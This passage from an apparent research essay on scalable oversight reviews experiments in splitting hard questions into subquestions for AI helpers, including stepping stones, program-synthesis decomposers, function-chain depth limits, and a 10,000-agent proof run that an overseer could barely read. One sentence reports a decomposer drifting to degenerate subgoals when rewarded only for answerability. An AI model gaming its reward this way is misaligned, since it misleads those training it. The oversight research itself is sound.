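The 2018 experiments didn't test how well anyone can ask subquestions, because a hand-written algorithm chose them. Ought ran experiments with people. In one, called relay programming, a programmer worked on a puzzle for about ten minutes and then passed the code and some notes to the next person, an arrangement Ought calls iteration. In another, which Ought reported in January 2020, participants judged arguments about film reviews. Each person saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Together they could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones, because arguments for false claims contained steps that looked implausible. But they often disagreed about individual steps, and Ought found the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps. Somebody else had already split the arguments into steps, so the experiment didn't measure how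 hard that is to do.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until it had summarised the whole book. People who had not read the book could judge each step because its input was short. Readers who knew the book gave the final summaries 6 out of 7 about 5% of the time and 5 out of 7 about 15% of the time. The split followed the order of the text, so nobody had to think of subquestions either.

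In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert and colleagues, 2023), a person wrote a program that split one type of question among several calls to a language model. The person then looked for the call that went wrong and refined that part or split it further. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo used in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% on judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on questions about research papers in language processing. These large gains came from human judgement about how to divide the work. But the person designed one split for a whole class of questions and could revise it after seeing where it failed, while an overseer with one new question has no known answers to test a split against.

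EleutherAI, an open research group, measured how the accuracy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, varied with problem depth. One task was nested arithmetic, such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, where depth is roughly the number of operations that must be done in sequence. After seeing ten worked examples, GPT-3 either answered directly or rewrote the expression step by step from the innermost bracket outwards. The other task used functions that each call the previous one twice, so the work roughly doubles with every level. GPT-3 listed the function calls it needed, then combined their values in later steps.

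| Depth | Nested, step by step | Nested, answered at once | Branching, split | Branching, answered at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Splitting helped at every depth, but accuracy fell faster than it would with a constant error rate per step. The share of intermediate steps with a mistake rose from 34% at depth 1 to 59% at depth 2 and 80% at depth 3. GPT-3 had to copy out the whole remaining expression at every step, so the steps became harder as the problem grew. This violated the assumption behind all our counts that the subquestions stay below the ability bound.

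On MathQA, a set of word problems with five possible answers each, GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22% with or without worked steps, close to the 20% expected from guessing. EleutherAI suspected that the solutions leave out the reasoning needed to get from the words to the calculation. GPT-3 is far weaker than current models, so its scores matter less now than the pattern that splitting helped when the steps were obvious but not when they were hard to find.

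### Questions written to help a solver

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the Right Questions*, tested whether a model can come up with a useful subquestion. One model reads a competition maths problem and writes a *stepping stone*, an easier related question. A second model, the solver, answers the stepping stone without seeing the original problem, then attempts the original given the stepping stone and its answer. Nobody checks that answer. This is close to the question loop with k = 1, except that models do everything, including writing the final answer.

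On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 hard problems, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B solved 69.8% on its own and 72.8% with one stone, a subquestion it had written itself, averaged over 20 runs per problem. A majority vote over three independent attempts, chosen to match the number of calls, gave 70.0%. Letting the solver revise its own solution gave 73.2%, about the same as adding one stone. The gain from stones remained with a majority vote over 20 attempts, which was right on 76.0% of the problems without stones and 79.0% with them. Older prompting methods, which tell a model to first recall a similar problem, make a plan or list subproblems, lowered accuracy to between 58.6% and 64.2%. Models that already reason at length seem to gain little from instructions to reason in a set way.

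Individual stones varied widely around the three-point average. For each problem, Hu and colleagues generated 20 stones and tried each one 20 times. Many stones left the solver worse off than having none, either because they pointed it in the wrong direction or, the researchers suspect, because it got the stone wrong and the wrong answer misled it. The best stone of the 20 raised accuracy by 13 points on average over three problem sets. The researchers used half of the attempts to pick the best stone and the other half to score it, so that lucky attempts during selection would not inflate its score. The best of 20 random competition problems gave no gain.

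An overseer could not pick the best stone this way, because doing so takes a set of attempts at the original problem and the right answer to mark them against. So the 13 points measure what perfect judgement about questions would add, and the three points are what an unselected question added. More reasoning by the model that wrote the stones raised the gain from the best stones much more than the gain from unselected ones. With little reasoning, the best stones added only five points across the three sets. On BeyondAIME, the average result was almost the same with little reasoning (72.7%) as with a lot (72.8%).

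Training can also help a model ask better questions. The researchers scored 20 stones for each of 918 older competition problems by how often the solver then succeeded, and trained two smaller models on the results. Stones from Qwen3-8B added 0.6 points on average over the three sets before training and 3.1 afterwards. When the researchers repeated the training with random scores, the model did noticeably worse on two of the three sets. The other model, Qwen2.5-32B, could not follow the instructions before training, but its stones added 2.9 points afterwards. Stones that worked best with one solver also helped weaker and stronger solvers about as much as stones selected with those solvers.

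The experiments with more than one stone come closest to measuring a progress law. In the sequential version, each new stone is supposed to bridge the remaining gap between the earlier stones and the problem. The table shows the average gain in percentage points for the two trained models, and the gains two simple laws predict from the first stone.

| Model that asked | First stone | Two more stones, measured | Two more, if each adds as much as the first | Two more, if the nth adds 1/n as much |
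|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1 | 1.7 | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.9 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 2.4 |

The measurements clearly rule out steady gains in accuracy. The 1/n law's prediction falls between the results for the two models, but gains that shrink by a constant factor also fit, if each stone adds 39% as much as the last for the smaller model and 59% as much for the larger. Three stones are too few to tell the two laws apart. For Qwen2.5-32B, a hundred stones would add 15 points in total under the 1/n law, and no more than 7 if the gains shrink by a constant factor.

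There are other reasons to be careful with these figures. The training covered only first stones, so later ones may be weaker. GPT-OSS-120B, without extra training, gained 3.9 points from the two further stones, more than its first stone had added on BeyondAIME. The model that asks sees the earlier stones but not their answers, so it can't respond to what the solver found. An overseer reading the answers could, and might do better.

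In the recursive version, each stone is meant to help with the one before it, as in a decomposition tree with a single branch. Its results fluctuated or got worse as the number of stones grew. The solver starts with the last stone, which is supposed to be the easiest, and a mistake there can affect all the others.

Most of the useful stones were variants of the original problem, not pieces of it. The researchers sorted the best stone for each of the 100 BeyondAIME problems, and found that 68 were the same problem with smaller numbers and 13 were special cases. Another eight asked for a general formula, three practised a technique, and only eight were intermediate steps whose answers the solution needs. This is partly because the instructions called for simpler versions, special cases and practice problems, and did not mention intermediate steps. Still, a subanswer can evidently help without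 being part of the final answer. The definition of a valid decomposition, in which correct subanswers determine the answer, would exclude most of these questions.

### Sensible questions that the solver can't use

A question that is good for one solver can be bad for another. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example*, Zenkner, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026) studied systems that write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. In one example, the intended program turns the list 9, 1, 4, 0, 1 into 14, 4 by subtracting 2 from every number, keeping the positive results and doubling them. One model, the *decomposer*, predicts what the data should look like after the next step. A second model, the *synthesizer*, writes an operation meant to produce that data. The system runs the operation, adds the result to the data, and repeats for up to ten steps.

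Suppose the decomposer proposes 7, 0, 2, 3, −1 as the first subgoal. This matches the intended list, 7, −1, 2, −2, −1, in three places out of five, but no single operation in the language can produce it, because the two 1s in the input would have to turn into different numbers. The usual training method, copying subgoals from a reference program, counts this as nearly correct. Zenkner and colleagues added a reward that depends on how likely the synthesizer is to write the right operation when given the subgoal.

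The table gives the share of tasks solved on two sets of list problems. Every system was trained on programs of one to four steps. "Reference subgoals" means the synthesizer received the subgoals of the reference program.

| Tasks | Steps in the program | Decomposer that copies | Decomposer trained against the synthesizer | Reference subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepcoder | 1 to 4 | 66.5% | 73.6% | 94.7% |
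| Deepcoder | 5 | 33.3% | 40.7% | 79.8% |
| Lambdabeam | 1 to 4 | 58.5% | 64.9% | 89.6% |
| Lambdabeam | 5 | 28.5% | 32.5% | 51.3% |

On the shorter Deepcoder tasks, subgoals that looked less like the reference were often easier for the synthesizer to act on. The copying decomposer matched the reference subgoal in 79.2% of steps and the other decomposer in only 31.7%, but the synthesizer wrote the right operation 73.0% of the time for the copying decomposer and 87.2% of the time for the other.

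The advantage grew with the length of the program. Zenkner and colleagues think the likely reason is that a subgoal the synthesizer can't use takes up one of the ten steps and leaves a useless result in the data that later steps build on, but they did not test this separately. As a rough illustration of how such losses build up, if all five steps had to succeed independently, the Deepcoder figures would correspond to success rates of 80% and 84% per step. Over ten steps, the same rates would give 11% and 17%, so the better decomposer would solve about 50% more tasks.

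Under the fixed-amount law, an overseer who wastes one subquestion in five needs 63 subquestions instead of 50. This assumes that a wasted subquestion doesn't affect later ones. In the list problems, however, a bad step makes the next ones harder, and no formula for N so far includes this effect.

The last column of the table is a reason not to read too much into the preference for unusual subgoals. The synthesizer solved far more tasks with the reference subgoals than with those from either decomposer. Across 2,000 Deepcoder tasks, the decomposer trained against the synthesizer succeeded on only about 63 where the reference subgoals failed. Most of the remaining failures come from not finding a good split, and only a small part from good splits that the synthesizer can't follow. On a third set of tasks, where the order of the steps is fixed, both decomposers solved 94.1% because there was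 no split to choose.

Rewarding questions only for being answerable does not work either. When Zenkner and colleagues removed the copying part of the training, the decomposer drifted to degenerate subgoals, and the system solved fewer than 20% of test tasks. Anyone training a model to propose subquestions for an overseer would have to guard against the same drift.

A repeat of the main comparison used Llama-3.1-8B, a pretrained language model, on 200 tasks. The untrained model solved 5 tasks directly and 15 with subgoals. It solved 56 after training on the task language. It solved 61 after further training by copying, compared with 69 after the same amount of extra training against the synthesizer. The methods ranked in the same order as in the other results, but this was a single run.

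### How much to ask for in one call

Choosing subquestions below the ability bound requires knowing where the bound is. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers*) measured it for eleven open-weight language models and then tried splitting questions at that point. The questions were chains of small functions. If lamp(x) is x + 2, door(x) is lamp(x) + 3 and bell(x) is door(x) + 1, then bell(4) is 10, and the chain has depth 3. Each model could write at most eight tokens, so it had no room to write out the intermediate steps.

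When answering in one call, every model got between 88% and 100% of chains right at depth 1, but none got more than 52% at depth 4 or 15% at depth 8. Zhang and colleagues then had a program split each chain into one call per function, starting from the innermost and putting each result into the next call. For eight of the models, accuracy at depth 8 rose to between 43% and 99%. One of these, Mistral-Small-24B, answered 70% of chains correctly at depth 24, which corresponds to 98.5% accuracy per call if errors are independent. Telling the model the order of the functions while still using a single call hardly helped.

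They defined the depth that one call can handle as the largest at which the model is right at least 80% of the time, which is an ability bound in our sense. It was 3 for one model, 2 for three models and 1 for the other seven. For all four models with a bound of 2 or 3, splitting at the bound worked worse than splitting into single levels. At depth 8, accuracy was between 24% and 51% when each call covered as many levels as the bound, and between 43% and 99% when each call covered one level.

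The reason is the arithmetic of errors in a chain. Let q(m) be the accuracy of a call that covers m levels. A chain of depth D takes D/m calls, all of which must be right, and independent errors give a success rate of

q(m)^(D/m).

The best m is the one with the smallest −ln q(m)/m, the error per level. A call that covers two levels at 80% accuracy is less reliable than two one-level calls if each of those is right more than 89.4% of the time, since 0.894² is about 0.8. Four such two-level calls are all right only 41% of the time. So for long chains, the overseer should choose a depth well below the one at which the helper is usually right. The puzzle run with more than a million moves used one move per call for the same reason.

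Splitting questions into smaller pieces did not help every model. With one level per call, the three OLMo-2 models reached only 4% to 6% accuracy at depth 8. At depth 2 they reached 37% to 59%, compared with 43% to 72% for a single call. If each call had been as reliable as a plain depth-1 question, two calls would have given the right answer at least 77% of the time. Something in the split format, perhaps reading a returned value in place of a function, seems to have made the calls harder for these models.

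In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained 120 small networks from scratch on nested plans, where the network had to remember which subgoal it was finishing. In the 114 runs that mastered the depths they had trained on, splitting solved at least 98.7% of deeper plans on average, while a single call solved at most 4%. Networks trained on deeper plans could handle deeper plans in a single call. Those trained on plans up to depth 2 could handle depth 2, and those trained up to depth 8 could handle depths of 9 to 12. The number of layers made no systematic difference. Training on deeper plans also reduced the average number of calls needed for plans too deep for a single call, from 20.8 to about 4.5. Distillation is supposed to produce these same improvements, but these networks learned from correct labels, not from answers that a weaker version had helped to produce.

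The chains follow the fixed-amount law by construction, since each call resolves a known number of levels. A program could split them because their structure was known in advance. They are good evidence about how errors accumulate once a question has been split, but they don't show how to find a split.

### What the extra calls buy

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Select-Then-Decompose*, compared several ways of splitting a task by their accuracy and the number of tokens they used, all with GPT-4o-mini. In the table's single-call method, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. In the "ask in turn" method (ReAct), the model sees each result before it chooses the next step. In the last two columns, the model plans all the steps before starting, either as one chain or as a network in which independent steps can run in parallel.

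| Task set | One call | Ask in turn | Plan, then run in a chain | Plan, then run in parallel where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 93.5 | 91.6 | 92.5 | 90.8 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 50.1 | 44.7 | 52.1 | 48.0 |
| Writing code (HumanEval) | 86.2 | 89.9 | 82.5 | 84.3 |
| Stories that answer 5 trivia questions | 49.6 | 61.5 | 62.5 | 64.3 |
| Stories that answer 10 trivia questions | 51.3 | 62.7 | 54.3 | 63.9 |
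| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 63.2 | 53.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Average | 65.7 | 67.3 | 67.8 | 69.4 |

The parallel plan had the best average, a little under four points above a single call, and used roughly four times as many tokens as the single-call methods. On the shorter trivia stories, planning in a chain used ten times as many tokens as the single-call method that used the most. The gains are concentrated in the stories, where each task consists of separate trivia questions and is easy to split. On school maths, a single call was best.

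Asking subquestions one at a time should beat planning them all in advance when later questions depend on earlier answers. It did for code, where the model can react to what it has already written. But on HotpotQA, where one fact often leads to the next, it had the lowest score in the table by about ten points. The theoretical advantage of asking one at a time evidently depends on how well the model uses each reply.

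Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the model that splits the problem and the model that answers the pieces, using versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on competition maths. A larger answering model improved accuracy much more than a larger splitting model. If this held for amplification, a better helper would improve results more than a better questioner. But competition maths has standard methods, and a small model can produce a passable plan for it. The difference between typical and best stepping stones in Hu and colleagues' experiments suggests that better questions would help a good deal if someone could recognise them.

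Their own proposal lets a model choose the method for each task, check its confidence in the result, and switch to a more elaborate method if that confidence is below 0.7. The model ended up using single-call methods about 85% of the time. On the code and HotpotQA tasks, it came close to the best accuracy with about a quarter of the average number of tokens. Much of the saving comes from not splitting questions that don't need it.

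We can learn little about the progress law from these comparisons, because each method contributes one data point and nobody varied the number of steps within a method. A four-point gain from four times the resources is compatible with diminishing returns, but also with a fixed benefit from splitting the question, however many steps are used.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known figures for a single question come from a different kind of run. According to Sunehag, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The claimed result is that a solution in three dimensions with a smooth external force can develop a singularity, a point where it breaks down, within a finite time. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens over 88 hours.

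OpenAI released a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. According to Sunehag, a paper posted the next day used a language model to inspect this version and build a further result on the theorem, and another study explained part of the construction in simpler terms. Neither is an independent check of the whole proof, which would also require confirming that the formal statement matches the claim in the announcement.

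Agents carried out this search, and no person chose the subquestions. On average, each agent exchanged 270 messages and wrote 13 million tokens. A person who read one message per second for all 88 hours would have read about 12% of the messages. The run shows how much work a system can now put into one question and how little of that work an overseer could read. Because there is no matching run with fewer agents, we can't tell whether the last thousand agents contributed as much as the first thousand, or anything at all.

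### When a person asks

The table shows who did what in the studies that split questions, and how the number of subquestions varied.

| Study | Who chose the split | Who answered the pieces | Number of subquestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reppert and colleagues | people, once for each type of question | a language model | set by the program that they wrote |
| EleutherAI | GPT-3, following worked examples | GPT-3 | grows with depth, up to 3 |
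| Hu and colleagues | a language model | a language model | up to 3 |
| Zenkner and colleagues | a trained decomposer | a trained synthesizer | up to 10 steps |
| Zhang and colleagues, function chains | a fixed program | a language model | up to 24 calls |
| Liu and colleagues | a language model | a language model | depends on the method |

None of these experiments has a person face one hard question, ask a helper about it and decide from each reply what to ask next. The experiments of Xu, Shi and their colleagues, including the one in which every question about deception went wrong, did involve people, but a model split the questions and the people supplied or reviewed answers. People might ask better questions than these models because they know what they want the answer for, or worse ones because they don't know what the helper can handle. The list problems show that a sensible subgoal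 can be useless to the model that receives it, and a person has no reward signal to reveal this before they ask.

The questions are also convenient for experiments because a program can mark each answer and the solver can already answer many of them alone. In Hu and colleagues' main comparison, the solver was right 70% of the time without help, so a three-point gain there comes from making a capable model slightly more reliable. An overseer's progress may be different on a question that the helper never gets right, or on one like the choice between two transit designs, where part of the work is deciding what counts as better.

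These studies also use too few subquestions to distinguish the laws that matter most. In the worked example, two of those laws still looked alike after 50 subquestions. The function chains reach 24 calls, but their progress per call is fixed in advance.

The model-only studies count calls and tokens, which keep getting cheaper. They can't show how many minutes a person needs to think of a subquestion, word it so that it makes sense without the context, and read the reply.
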